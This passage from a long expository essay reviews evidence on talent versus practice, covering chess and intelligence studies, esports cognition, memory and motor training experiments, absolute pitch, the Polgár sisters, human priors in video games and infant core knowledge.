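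### Intelligence and chess skill

In 1927 Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik reported that eight chess grandmasters did no better than non-players on tests of general intelligence and visual memory, even though chess seems the game most likely to reward intelligence. Eight people are too few to reveal a moderate difference, and some recent studies had only 20 or so. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues therefore pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (2016).

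"The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill", a 2016 meta-analysis, found that chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems, such as predicting the next item in a pattern), 0.25 with short-term memory, 0.24 with processing speed and 0.22 with knowledge gained from experience, such as vocabulary. Each ability explains 5% or 6% of the variance in skill. These shares overlap, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others, so they don't add up to 23%. Full-scale IQ correlated with skill at only 0.10, but that was an average of six correlations, one of which was −0.51. Without that one, the average was 0.24.

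These results contradict a claim that Ericsson and two co-authors made in 2007, that there is no correlation between IQ and expert performance in chess. In Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016), the press release for the analysis, the university went further and said the result refutes theories that expertise comes solely from intensive training. But 6% is small next to the 26% that practice explained in games, and Ericsson's more careful claim was that ability loses its influence as people become experts. The pooled data partly support him:

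| Group tested | Correlation of chess skill with fluid reasoning | Correlation of chess skill with visuospatial ability |
|---|---|---|
| Children and teenagers | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Adults | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Unranked players | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Ranked players | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Visuospatial ability, the ability to picture shapes and move them around in the mind, had almost no connection with chess skill among adults. In *Visuo-spatial abilities of chess players*, Waters, Gobet and Leyden had found the same for visual memory in 36 adult players. Numerical ability had the strongest correlation with skill of any ability, at 0.35. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest this may be because mathematics and chess both require people to work through a sequence of operations towards a goal. There were too few studies to check whether this correlation also weakens among adults or ranked players.

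Among ranked players, a correlation of 0.14 means that a player who scores one standard deviation higher in fluid reasoning is rated about 28 points higher on average (0.14 × 200, the usual standard deviation of ratings). Against an otherwise similar opponent, that player would be expected to score about 54 points in a hundred games instead of 50.

It is unclear whether age, experience or the type of measurement causes the drop from 0.32. All the adults were ranked, while most of the children were not. The ranked players' skill was measured by their ratings, but nearly all the unranked players took a chess test, such as choosing the best move in a position. Such a test resembles an intelligence test, so a child who concentrates well may do well on both. The ranked players were also unusually alike in strength, with a standard deviation of 148 rating points. Correcting for this with a standard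 formula raises their correlation from 0.14 to about 0.19, so their similarity explains only part of the drop.

Chess players score on average about half a standard deviation higher on cognitive tests than non-players, according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?*. Chess might have raised their scores, but people with stronger cognitive abilities may also be more likely to take up chess and excel at it, as *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* points out. *The effect of chess on cognition* compared 19 players with 19 other people on 27 measures and found a significant difference on only one, about what chance alone would produce. But with groups that small, a true difference of half a standard deviation would reach significance only about one time in three.

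### Children in Oxfordshire chess clubs

The correlation of −0.51 came from *Does Chess Need Intelligence?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2007), a study of 57 children in school chess clubs who had been playing for about four years. The children took four parts of a standard intelligence test: defining words, copying patterns with coloured blocks, searching for symbols and repeating lists of digits. They also took a 55-question chess test on rules and puzzles. The researchers estimated each child's practice from interviews and parents' reports, and the children kept practice diaries for about half a year.

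Age and sex explained about 40% of the variance in the chess test scores. Adding IQ raised this to about 55%, and adding practice raised it to 86%. IQ still predicted the scores once practice was included, though less strongly. Bilalić and colleagues entered IQ before practice, so any variance the two shared was attributed to IQ. They justified this order by arguing that intelligence might lead a child to practise chess, while chess practice is unlikely to raise intelligence.

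Twenty-three of the children, all boys, played in tournaments and had ratings. Their average IQ was 133, compared with 114 for the others, and they had typically spent about 630 hours on chess, compared with about 80. But among these boys, higher IQs tended to go with lower ratings (correlation −0.51) and less practice (−0.44). Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the less intelligent boys had needed more practice to reach a similar level. The boys were also a selected group, and such selection can make ability and practice appear negatively related even when both improve everyone's play.

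Allowing for practice weakens the negative link between IQ and rating to about −0.32, which could easily arise by chance among 23 people. Among the same boys, the link between IQ and chess test scores was only −0.21. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that intelligence holds strong young players back, but it does show that a boy with an IQ of 115 or less could be among the best players in the group if he practised enough.

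Other studies of children also give mixed results. *The general intelligence and spatial abilities of gifted young Belgian chess players* (1992), by Frydman and Lynn, reported that 33 tournament players aged 8 to 13 had an average IQ of 121, and that the stronger players scored higher on the half of the test that uses few words. Frydman and Lynn concluded that chess requires spatial ability. Bilalić and colleagues reply that several tests in that half don't measure spatial ability, and that most depend heavily on speed. In their own study, copying block patterns didn't predict chess skill, but repeating digits and searching for symbols did.

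All these children had already been playing for some time, so studying beginners helps show which came first. Burgoyne and colleagues describe a study of 21 children just starting chess whose intelligence scores correlated at 0.47 with their ability to predict the best next move. That suggests intelligence helps at the start, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

People also disagree about whether more intelligence still helps those who are already well above average. Malcolm Gladwell argued in 2008 that IQ points beyond about 120 bring no measurable advantage. Kell and Wai give evidence against this in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, using people who took an American university admissions test at 12 or 13. Of those who scored in the top 1% for their age, 24% later earned a doctorate and 5% held a patent. The figures were 31% and 13% for the top 0.5%, and 44% and 15% for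 the top 0.01%. This evidence concerns academic careers rather than games, but no comparable study has tested children before their first chess lesson and followed them to their adult ratings.

### Intelligence and practice over a career

*The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues, 2019) tracked the ratings and number of tournament games of 90 Austrian chess players from 1994 to 2016. The players had taken intelligence tests in 2003 or 2004. With the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. According to Hess, practice explained 34% of the variance, intelligence 5%, and the two combined 47%.

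Intelligence and practice together explain a larger share of the differences in skill than the sum of their separate shares, as would happen if intelligence affects how much a player gains from practice. In that case, the gap between a more and a less intelligent player would widen as both practise. Neither factor alone would account for the gap, because it would disappear if the players were equally intelligent or if neither had played.

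Vaci and colleagues counted only tournament games as practice. If more intelligent players also study more at home, they will seem to gain more from each game even if they don't. In a University of Graz news release, Roland Grabner, one of the researchers, said that numerical intelligence helps players most because they use it to calculate moves, while visual-spatial thinking hardly matters. This agrees with the studies that Burgoyne and colleagues pooled, but those include Grabner's earlier study of Austrian players, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

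The statistician Bruno Wiesend argued in *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (2022) that the 2019 results are wrong. One of his objections is that the players took the intelligence tests only once, although reasoning ability declines with age. This matters less if players rank in roughly the same order on reasoning ability as they age. Another is that the players had volunteered in return for information about their intelligence and personality. If strong players who expected low scores stayed away, the link between intelligence and rating would look stronger than it is.

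Wiesend's most serious objection is that the statistical model treated repeated ratings of one player as if they came from different people. With about 20 ratings each, 90 players supply about 1,800 ratings, but each player's ratings are similar to one another. Counting them all as separate evidence can make a chance pattern look like a firm result. Wiesend ran the same model on 90 randomly chosen German players and found that those who played 60 games a year had significantly higher ratings than those who played 20. When he gave each player an individual curve, the number of games had a moderate effect in youth and none in adulthood. He concluded that strong players play more because they enjoy winning.

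Wiesend's German data included no intelligence scores, so he couldn't test whether more intelligent players gain more from practice. The journal reviewed his complaint and left the paper unchanged. The idea that more intelligent players gain more fits Ackerman's theory that reasoning ability keeps mattering in tasks that present new problems. But the objection about repeated ratings is sound, and the evidence for the idea is weaker than 22 years of ratings would suggest.

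### Eyesight and height

Visual acuity is easier to measure than intelligence and harder to change by practice. In 1996 Daniel Laby and colleagues reported that 387 professional baseball players in the Los Angeles Dodgers organisation had an average acuity of about 20/13, meaning that the average player could read letters from 20 feet that someone with 20/20 vision could read only from 13 feet. This comparison exaggerates the players' advantage, because healthy young adults usually see better than 20/20.

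Good eyesight plausibly helps a batter see the ball's spin. Practice can't reshape the eye, but scores on a visual acuity test also depend on how well the brain uses the image, which may improve with training. *Enhanced predictive saccade strategies and spatial prediction accuracy in first-person shooter-specialized players* (Koshizawa, Ledvina and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people who play action video games see finer detail than people who don't. Laby's team tested men who were already professionals, so the results can't show how well the players saw as children.

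Height is the clearest case of a trait that doesn't result from training. Players in the National Basketball Association (NBA) average about 199 centimetres, so a typical player is taller than roughly 999 in 1,000 American men. Yet Kell and Wai cite studies in which professional players' heights had little or no correlation with their performance, and sometimes a negative one.

Kell and Wai treat this as a case of range restriction, which may also hide an effect of intelligence among chess masters. But chess masters differ from the general population far less in intelligence than the professionals do in height. We also know that the difference in height came before the practice, while the cause of the difference in intelligence is less certain.

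### Reaction speed and aim in esports

Video games reward quick reactions more obviously than chess does. *Cognitive expertise in esport experts* (Miao, He and colleagues, 2024) pooled 15 studies, with 1,085 players in total, that compared experts (professionals and others ranked in the top 1%) with amateurs. Across all the tests, the experts scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, so the average expert would outscore about 65% of amateurs.

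The experts' lead was largest in spatial tasks such as remembering locations (0.82). They were ahead by 0.56 in accuracy but only 0.22 in speed, and the speed lead was not statistically significant. Non-professional players in the top 1% had an overall lead of 0.03. That estimate comes from three studies, and its margin of error runs from −0.62 to 0.67, so it doesn't show that general abilities are unimportant at that level.

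Comparisons with people who play little or not at all show larger differences in speed. In *Biomarkers of professional cybersportsmen*, professionals at the shooting game Counter-Strike reacted 25 to 64 milliseconds faster than novices on three tests. *Psychomotor Performance in Esports Players* (Szabo, Stoian and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 people who played League of Legends, a team strategy game, for at least 20 hours a week with 36 people who played video games for less than 10 hours a week or not regularly. The League of Legends players reacted about 45 milliseconds faster with the right hand and 48 with the left. They also hit each target 117 milliseconds faster with the mouse in the right hand and 156 faster with it in the left.

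Such differences are large enough to matter in a fast game, but we learn little from the study about why some players are better than others. Szabo and colleagues compared keen players with other people and didn't record the players' competitive ranks, so they couldn't compare strong players with weak ones. They also ran the tests in a web browser and had no record of the computers, screens or mice used. A faster screen or mouse can by itself save some milliseconds.

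Practice could explain the players' advantage with both hands, without any general quickness that existed before they took up the game. League of Legends players use one hand for the mouse and the other for the keyboard, so both hands get practice at responding to events on a screen. Reaction times can also change quickly. *The relationship between esports and cognitive function* (Lu, Lee and Yoon, 2026) describes an experiment in which 34 esports players reacted faster immediately after half an hour of moderate cycling. Szabo and colleagues report that in *Amplifying Cognitive Functions in Amateur Esports Athletes* (Lachowicz, Serweta-Pawlik and colleagues, 2024), amateur players' reaction time also improved after short virtual reality training. A single reaction test is therefore a poor measure of an inborn limit.

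Miao and colleagues argue that experts had some of their advantage before they trained, because game training in experiments improves spatial ability by 0.26 to 0.45 standard deviations, too little to explain a lead of 0.82. But professionals have played for years, far longer than participants in a typical training experiment, so their lead could also come from more practice. The gap between experts and amateurs was wider in studies of older players, as one would expect if it grows with experience.

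Testing people before they learn a game gives better evidence. Miao and colleagues cite a study in which novices played Counter-Strike for 28 days. Those whose brains had responded more strongly to targets in an earlier attention test tended to reach a higher level. This suggests that some differences in attention exist before players gain skill, but the study covers only the first month of play.

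Lu and colleagues searched for studies of competitive players and found only nine that met their criteria. They concluded that the evidence can't show whether esports improves cognitive abilities or people with better abilities succeed at esports. Findings also differ on which abilities matter. Fourteen professionals at the shooting game Overwatch scored below the norm on spatial working memory tasks, where Miao and colleagues found the largest advantage. In a Korean professional league, the 12 players who took part in most of the season solved 82% of mental rotation problems, compared with 69% for the other 43. Those 12 may have played more because they were better, or they may have improved by playing more.

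### Reading the opponent earlier

A player who anticipates what will happen can respond sooner without reacting faster. Suppose a goalkeeper facing a penalty takes 200 milliseconds to react and another 400 to reach the corner, while the ball arrives 440 milliseconds after the kick. A keeper who waits for the kick gets there after 600 milliseconds, and reacting 45 milliseconds faster, the advantage Szabo and colleagues found in gamers, only reduces this to 555, which is still too late. But if a keeper with ordinary reactions can tell the direction from the kicker's run-up, 200 milliseconds before the kick, the keeper gets there 400 milliseconds after it and can save the shot.

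According to Miao and colleagues, an earlier pooled analysis of traditional sports found that anticipation and decision-making distinguish experts from amateurs best, while basic abilities such as ignoring distractions distinguish them poorly. Most esports researchers test general abilities, so Miao and colleagues' own analysis contained no studies of anticipation or decision-making. It may have missed much of what makes professionals good.

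Koshizawa and colleagues tested anticipation in 17 gamers, who watched a red dot rise along a curve, like a thrown ball, and disappear halfway. The gamers had to look at where it would land as soon as they could predict it, and press a button when they thought it had arrived. The six who specialised in shooting games and had played in tournaments moved their eyes to the landing place earlier than the other 11, and predicted it more accurately. Koshizawa and colleagues suggest that competitive shooting games develop this skill. But the study was small and tested the players only once, so the difference could also be due to chance, or to an ability that drew the six to shooting games.

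Experts' advantage in perception often shrinks or disappears outside their game, which is a stronger sign that it comes from learning. Bilalić and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment in which chess players were better than others at judging whether two boards were the same when the boards held chess pieces, but not when dots replaced the pieces. A general gift for seeing patterns should have helped with both. Miao and colleagues describe a similar result in esports, where experts lost much of their advantage in controlling movements when they had to use an unfamiliar device.

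Players can't have game-specific knowledge before they learn the game, but they may differ in how quickly they acquire it. Szabo and colleagues cite a study of League of Legends players in which gaming history and number of ranked matches predicted rank better than general cognitive styles did. Stronger players may also choose to play more, which could explain part of this result.

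## Training experiments and planned upbringings

Strong players may practise more because they are already good, and surveys and one-off tests of experienced players can't rule this out. Experiments can, because the researchers set how much each participant practises. If participants then improve, practice is the most likely cause, and if some improve more than others after the same practice, differences in hours can't be the reason.

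### The student who repeated 79 digits

In the late 1970s Anders Ericsson and William Chase, who had proposed chunking theory with Simon, set out to train one person's memory for digits and watch how it improved. They recruited Steve Faloon. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson remembers him as a very typical student of their university. An experimenter gave Faloon random digits, one per second, and he repeated them in order. After a correct answer the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one digit shorter, so he always worked near his limit. After half of the lists he described what he had been thinking.

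Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, report that one subject's average digit span rose from 7 to 70 over 18 months, with 160 hours of regular practice and about 40 hours of side experiments. He reached 79 after more than 230 hours, according to *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), and by then he did as well on other digit tests as memory experts with lifelong training.

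Faloon was a very good long-distance runner, and on the fifth day he began turning digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3:49.2, close to the world record for the mile. Later he turned digits that didn't make a plausible time into ages or dates, so that 893 became 89.3, the age of a very old man. But these codes can't explain the whole gain. If he could hold seven items and each stood for at most four digits, he should have stopped improving at 28 digits.

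He got further by deciding in advance how to arrange the groups of digits. When he stalled at around 18 digits, he began sorting the groups into larger groups, and when he stalled again he added another level. Chase and Ericsson confirmed this structure by giving him one group from a list and asking him for the one next to it. He took 4.4 seconds on average if the two belonged to the same larger group and 10 seconds if they did not.

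Two other people show how much the method mattered. Chase and Ericsson taught Faloon's system to another runner, who after about 75 hours was doing better than Faloon had at that stage. A woman who practised for about 100 hours invented her own codes from dates and times of day, but never planned how to arrange them. She got stuck at about 18 digits and eventually gave up. This comparison fits Ericsson's later complaint that a total of hours ignores the quality of practice. Two people with average memory spans also learned a method in a 1987 experiment, *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, and became able to reproduce lists of 80 to 90 digits, though some of the lists were presented much more slowly than Faloon's.

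After three months of practice, the researchers switched Faloon from digits to letters, and his span fell back to about six consonants. He also never grouped more than five digits into one code. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory still held only three or four units, and that he had learned through practice to work around that limit. They saw no sign of a ceiling on digit span, and the world record has since reached 547 digits, according to Hambrick and colleagues. But a handful of volunteers can't show whether most people could reach 79 digits, or how long they would need.

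### Twins who practised the same task

In 1996 Fox, Hershberger and Bouchard published an experiment on how much people differ after equal practice. They tested twins raised in separate homes, 64 identical pairs and 32 fraternal pairs. Such twins have no shared home to make them alike, so the correlation between identical twins is itself an estimate of heritability. The task was rotary pursuit, in which a person tries to keep a pointer on a moving target. Every twin completed five blocks of trials on each of three days.

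*Nature, nurture, and expertise* reports that average time on target rose from about 15% to about 60%. The scores also spread out, because some twins improved more than others. Heritability rose from about 55% to about 70%, and how quickly a person improved within a block was also highly heritable. Yet after three days' training, even the least gifted twins did better than the most gifted had done on their first attempts.

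Heritability rose while the total variance was growing, so the genetic differences must have widened. If the variance doubled from 100 units to 200, for instance, the genetic part would have grown from 55 to 140 and everything else only from 45 to 60. The deliberate practice theory predicts the opposite. In the Swedish study of musical listening, the genetic part had stayed the same, but those twins had chosen how much to practise and took a test of something they had not specifically practised.

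Two features of the experiment weaken this evidence. Time on target can't fall below zero, so scores bunch together when the average is 15%, and some of the later spread would have appeared even if everyone had learned equally well. And with only 64 pairs of identical twins, a correlation of 0.55 has a margin of error from about 0.35 to 0.70, so the rise in heritability could be due to chance.

But an earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Williams and Gross (1980), in *Heritability of Motor Skill*, gave 22 identical and 41 fraternal twin pairs 72 trials of balancing on an unstable platform over six days. Heritability was low at first and then settled at about 65%. Both experiments lasted no more than a week, however.

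Because everyone practised equally, these figures are also probably higher than they would be among players whose practice ranges from 3,000 to 25,000 hours.

### One exercise programme for 98 families

A much larger experiment concerned endurance, which matters in many sports. In the 1990s the HERITAGE Family Study put inactive adults in the United States and Canada through the same 20-week exercise programme. The main measure was maximal oxygen uptake, the most oxygen the body can use per minute during hard exercise. Claude Bouchard (not the Bouchard of the twin experiment) and colleagues analysed 481 white participants from 98 families in *Familial aggregation of V˙o2 max response to exercise training* (1999). They tested everyone twice before the programme and twice after it.

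Oxygen uptake rose by about 400 millilitres a minute on average, but individual gains ranged from little or nothing to more than a litre. Missed sessions are unlikely to explain much of this variation, since a later analysis, *Variation in cycling exercise mechanical efficiency in the HERITAGE Family Study*, had 730 participants even though it included only people who had attended at least 57 of the 60 sessions. Gains also ran in families, with 2.5 times as much variance between families as within them. Bouchard and colleagues put the upper limit on the heritability of the gain at 47%. It is an upper limit because parents and children who live together share meals and habits as well as genes.

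The range of gains exaggerates how much people really differ, because fitness tests are imprecise and people have good and bad days. Researchers can estimate the size of this error by testing a control group that does not train. Suppose that the changes in the trained group have a standard deviation of 200 millilitres, and those in the control group one of 150. The standard deviation of the true differences in response is then

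√(200² − 150²) ≈ 132

If the control group's changes also varied by 200, the estimate would be zero, giving no evidence that some people respond better to training than others. Nobody can do this calculation for HERITAGE because it had no control group (*Effects of exercise training on ANGPTL3/8 and ANGPTL4/8*).

Xiao and Ren (2025), in *Inter-Individual Heterogeneity in Aerobic Training Adaptations*, reviewed 78 studies of aerobic training and found that only 15 had allowed for such error. They calculated 31 estimates of the true differences in fitness, blood pressure and similar measures. In 24 of them, the margin of error included zero or lay entirely below it. The same was true of all 11 pooled estimates from earlier reviews. They concluded that too little evidence shows that people differ in how well they respond to training.

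That conclusion is reasonable for many small studies, but failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists. When Xiao and Ren pooled the results for systolic blood pressure, their best estimate of the variance in true response was 35, a standard deviation of about 6 points. They describe a change of more than 5 points as potentially important to health. The margin of error for the variance ran from just below 0 to 71, so the data are compatible with no differences between people and with large ones.

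Random error also can't explain why relatives improved by similar amounts, because an error in measuring a father would not tend to match an error in measuring his daughter. *The gene SMART study* cites an experiment in which identical twins' changes in oxygen uptake after 15 weeks of training were more than 4.6 times as similar within pairs as between pairs. Larger collections of data suggest a weaker effect. *The Beneficial Effects of Physical Activity* pooled twin studies and found a correlation of 0.38 between identical twins' gains, with wide uncertainty. Since that correlation includes the effects of a shared upbringing, it suggests that genes explain at most about 38% of the variance in measured gains.

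Nobody has found the genes responsible for these differences. *Genome wide association study of response to interval and continuous exercise training* searched the DNA of 507 people and found no variant that passed the usual significance threshold, but a study that small would miss variants with small effects. People probably do gain different amounts from the same exercise, partly for genetic reasons, but the differences are probably smaller than the range of gains, from nothing to over a litre, suggests.

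### Teaching absolute pitch

Absolute pitch is the ability to name a musical note without a reference note. It has often served as an example of an inborn gift because it is rare and runs in families. Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, cite an estimate that one person in 10,000 has it. Many researchers believe it requires both a genetic predisposition and musical training in early childhood.

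The Japanese psychologist Ayako Sakakibara tested whether absolute pitch can be taught. In *A Longitudinal Study of a Process for Acquiring Absolute Pitch* (1999), Sakakibara trained one three-year-old every day for 19 months to identify nine chords. According to the method's inventor, a child who can do this has absolute pitch for all the white keys of the piano. In a later study, *A longitudinal study of the process of acquiring absolute pitch*, Sakakibara trained 24 children between the ages of two and six who did not have absolute pitch. Two stopped the training, and the other 22 all acquired it.

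The children's mistakes changed as they learned. At first they recognised chords mainly by how high or low they sounded. Gradually they paid more attention to chroma, the quality that makes every C sound like a C whichever octave it is in. The web page *chord trainer*, which appears to describe the same children, reports a schedule of four or five sessions a day, almost every day, and says the two who left did so for personal reasons.

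The study had no control group, but one was hardly necessary because absolute pitch is so rare. Even if each child had had a 50% chance of developing it without the training, 22 or more of the 24 would have done so only about once in 56,000 tries. Rare genes therefore can't be necessary for a child who starts early and practises this much. They might still affect how quickly a child learns, or who acquires the ability from ordinary music lessons. Parents who will organise several sessions a day are also unusual, and may be more musical than most. Naming notes is only a small part of musicianship, so the result doesn't show that these children could all become fine violinists.

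Adults learn absolute pitch less reliably than children. Wong and colleagues recruited 48 adult musicians for an eight-week online course, but most withdrew or fell behind, and only 12 entered the final analysis. The Psychonomic Society's *From pitchy to pitch perfect* reports that by the end these 12 could name an average of seven of the 12 notes, with individual results ranging from three to all twelve, at 90% accuracy and in about two seconds. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* (Van Hedger, Heald and Nusbaum, 2019) had earlier reported that its best learner passed every test after eight weeks and kept the ability for at least four months. Wong and colleagues object that the two best learners in that study could already name 60% to 70% of notes before they started.

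The adults' course lasted 25 hours at most, while the children practised several times a day over a much longer period, so comparing them doesn't show that the ability becomes harder to learn after early childhood. A fair comparison would give both groups the same training.

### The Polgár sisters

All these experiments are short compared with a career in games. Faloon's 230 hours are about 2% of the 11,053 the average Buenos Aires master needed, and the rotary pursuit twins practised for three days. The tasks are also much simpler than chess. *Within-session verbal learning slope is predictive of lifespan delayed recall* notes that the few twin studies of learning have mostly dealt with basic movements or conditioning. A fast start in such a task may be a poor predictor of who will be ahead after ten years.

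The Hungarian educational psychologist László Polgár came close to controlling his daughters' practice for ten years, which no laboratory could do. He believed that any healthy child could become outstanding in some field, given an early start and intensive teaching, and he planned to raise his children this way before he had any. He and his wife Klára, a teacher, educated their three daughters at home. By the family's account, they chose chess after the eldest, Susan, came across a chess set when she was about four. The girls practiced under supervision from a very young age, for many hours a day over more than a decade, which is the pattern Ericsson and Charness describe for elite performers in general.

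All three Polgár sisters became exceptional players. Susan and Judit became grandmasters, and Sofia became an international master, one title below. Their peak FIDE ratings were 2577 for Susan, 2505 for Sofia and 2735 for Judit, the youngest. Judit became a grandmaster at 15, younger than anyone before her, and later ranked among the ten best players in the world.

The case is good evidence for the power of early training because Polgár committed to teaching his own children before he could see any sign of talent, whereas a coach can pick promising pupils. If reaching a 2500 rating required a rare gift distributed at random across families, it would be extremely unlikely for all three of his children to reach it.

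But all three sisters could have inherited a talent for chess, or a willingness to study it all day, from their parents. They also shared a home, a teacher and strong training partners. These possible causes didn't vary independently, so we can't separate their effects by studying one family. The case is also famous because the plan worked, and parents who tried something similar and failed would have attracted much less attention.

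The differences between the sisters are just as hard to interpret. By the Elo formula, Judit at her peak had an expected score of about 79 points in 100 games against Sofia at hers. Genetic differences could explain part of that gap. But unlike the twins in the laboratory, the sisters did not practise for equal, recorded hours, and Judit grew up with two strong older players to learn from. To separate inheritance from training, someone would have to raise unrelated adopted children on the same plan and record how each child practised.

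## Experiments on what every player brings to a new game

Researchers can study what all players know before their first lesson by changing the game so that something people normally know about the world no longer helps. Even an ideal experiment with adopted children would not reveal this shared knowledge, because it would only explain why some of them became stronger players than others.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) began with a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders and platforms to reach a princess. Forty people played it without instructions and were not even told which figure they controlled. They finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 actions. Another 40 people played the same game with new graphics that hid which objects were ladders, enemies or the goal. They took about two minutes and 6,500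 actions.

For comparison, the researchers trained a program by reinforcement learning. The game gave a reward only at the end, and standard methods learn too slowly from such a rare reward, so they used a method that also encourages a kind of curiosity-driven exploration. The program took about 4 million actions to solve either version, about 1,300 times as many as people needed with the original graphics and 600 times as many as with the new ones. The new graphics therefore removed only a small part of the human advantage. Players still knew, for instance, that things fall and that the left arrow key usually moves a figure to the left.

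### One game, redrawn to hide what players know

The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player's figure has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The game restarts after every death. The redrawn versions kept the original layout, goal and shortest route. For each version, Dubey and colleagues recruited 120 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The only instruction was to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys, and each person could play only one version.

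| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders look normal but need a zigzag of key presses to climb | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meanings masked: plain coloured blocks replace the key, door, enemies and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Uses masked: empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
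| Meanings reversed: harmful things look attractive and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Similarity removed: uses masked, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects hidden: meanings masked, and decoy blocks cover the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Everything masked | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Recognizing the objects helped players work out the goal. In the original game nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but when both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Misleading pictures, with enemies and spikes drawn as coins and ice cream and the ladder as fire, made players take almost two minutes longer than they did with plain blocks.

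Dubey and colleagues concluded that general knowledge matters more than specific knowledge. By general knowledge they meant, for example, that distinct things are worth visiting and that things which look alike behave alike, whereas knowing that keys open doors is specific. The totals in the table exaggerate the difference, however, because some versions build on others. Masking meanings added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and hiding the objects as well added another 3.4. Masking uses added 2.9 minutes, and removing similarity added another 2.9, so the four increases are fairly close. The decoys used to hide the objects also drew players who look for distinct things to the wrong places.

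Masking everything at once added about 18 minutes, more than these four increases combined (11.7 minutes), as one would expect if players who lose one kind of clue fall back on another. Players' routes through this version were almost random, and many who finished said they had done it only by memorising the game. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the quitters were mostly the slower players, the 20-minute average is too low.

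Visual clutter probably doesn't explain why people slowed down in the redrawn games. Dubey and colleagues tested this by giving their program similar versions of the smaller game, because the large one was too hard for it. Clutter would slow down any player, but masking meanings, uses or objects made no significant difference to the program. The comparison used only five successful training runs per version, though, too few to rule out moderate effects.

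The program did need nearly twice as many actions when similarity was removed. It used a convolutional neural network, which applies the same pattern detectors to every part of the picture and therefore tends to treat things that look alike in the same way. So the program also had a prior, although nobody had told it about ladders or keys.

The last experiments changed how the game worked instead of how it looked. One version rotated the game 90 degrees, so things fell sideways, and another reversed the arrow keys. Players took close to three minutes in both, about 1.2 minutes more than in the original, and died more often. This doesn't show that knowledge of gravity or the controls is unimportant, because things still fell in one constant direction, and players could discover the reversed keys with a few presses and use the new rule from then on. When the researchers masked everything, reversed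 gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Prior knowledge can also hold players back. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space between them. Thirty people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

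### Why prior knowledge need not be innate

The players were adults with decades of experience with solid objects, and many had presumably played video games before. The experiments measure how much this prior knowledge helped them. Experiments on adults' playing times can't show whether such knowledge is learned or innate, because an expectation learned at three months would help a 30-year-old player as much as one present at birth.

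To explore where this knowledge comes from, Dubey and colleagues compare their results with child development. Infants seem to have a primitive notion of objects at two months and to group things by similarity at three to five months. They learn to tell a step they can walk down from a cliff at about 18 months, and can recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The researchers note that the knowledge children acquire earliest also helped players most. This match is weak evidence, because losing each kind of knowledge hurt players' performance by such similar amounts, and because knowledge that appears early may still be learned.

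The word "object" also means different things in the two fields. In the game experiments, the object prior is the expectation that distinct-looking things are worth visiting. Infant researchers mostly study whether babies expect things to hold together, move along continuous paths and go on existing when hidden. Every version of the game followed those principles, at least until the player's figure died and returned to the start. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well people could play without those principles.

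### What infants expect of objects

In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) argues that infants have six systems of core knowledge, for objects, places, number, geometry, agents (beings that act to reach goals) and social beings. In her account, these systems work from birth, operate unconsciously throughout life and exist in many other animals. The evidence about objects comes largely from experiments that measure how long infants look at events. Infants usually look less at something the more often they see it, and look longer again when they notice a change in it.

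Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke used this method with four-month-olds. They showed each infant a rod with its middle hidden behind a block until the infant lost interest. Then they removed the block and showed either one whole rod or two short rods with a gap between them. An infant who had assumed that the rod continued behind the block should have looked longer at the two pieces. Infants did so when the rod's visible ends had moved back and forth together, as if they had seen one connected rod. When the rod had stood still, they looked equally long at both displays. Infants of this age seem to use motion, more than shape or alignment, to decide what counts as one object.

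Older infants still don't use everything they see to work out how many objects there are. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe, which came out in turn from opposite sides of a screen and were never visible together. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised by one object than by two, although they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different. In another experiment, objects appeared in turn from behind two screens, and nothing crossed the visible gap between them. This time, infants looked longer when there was only one object. Spelke concludes that infants follow objects by their continuous existence and movement rather than by their form or function. On this view, an infant could follow a moving figure on a screen long before knowing that it was a monster.

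Other experiments suggest that infants have expectations about agents. For example, they look longer when a figure takes an unnecessary detour to its goal. Such expectations would help a game player predict an opponent, but the evidence for innate social knowledge has proved less reliable than the evidence for innate knowledge of objects.

### Doubts about the infant evidence

Infants seem to understand hidden objects at a younger age in tests of looking than in tests of reaching. Jean Piaget concluded that infants don't understand that hidden objects still exist until they are eight or nine months old, because younger ones don't search for them. Many researchers have also found that younger infants don't search. These infants might know where the object is but be unable to plan the search, or looking might require less knowledge than searching does.

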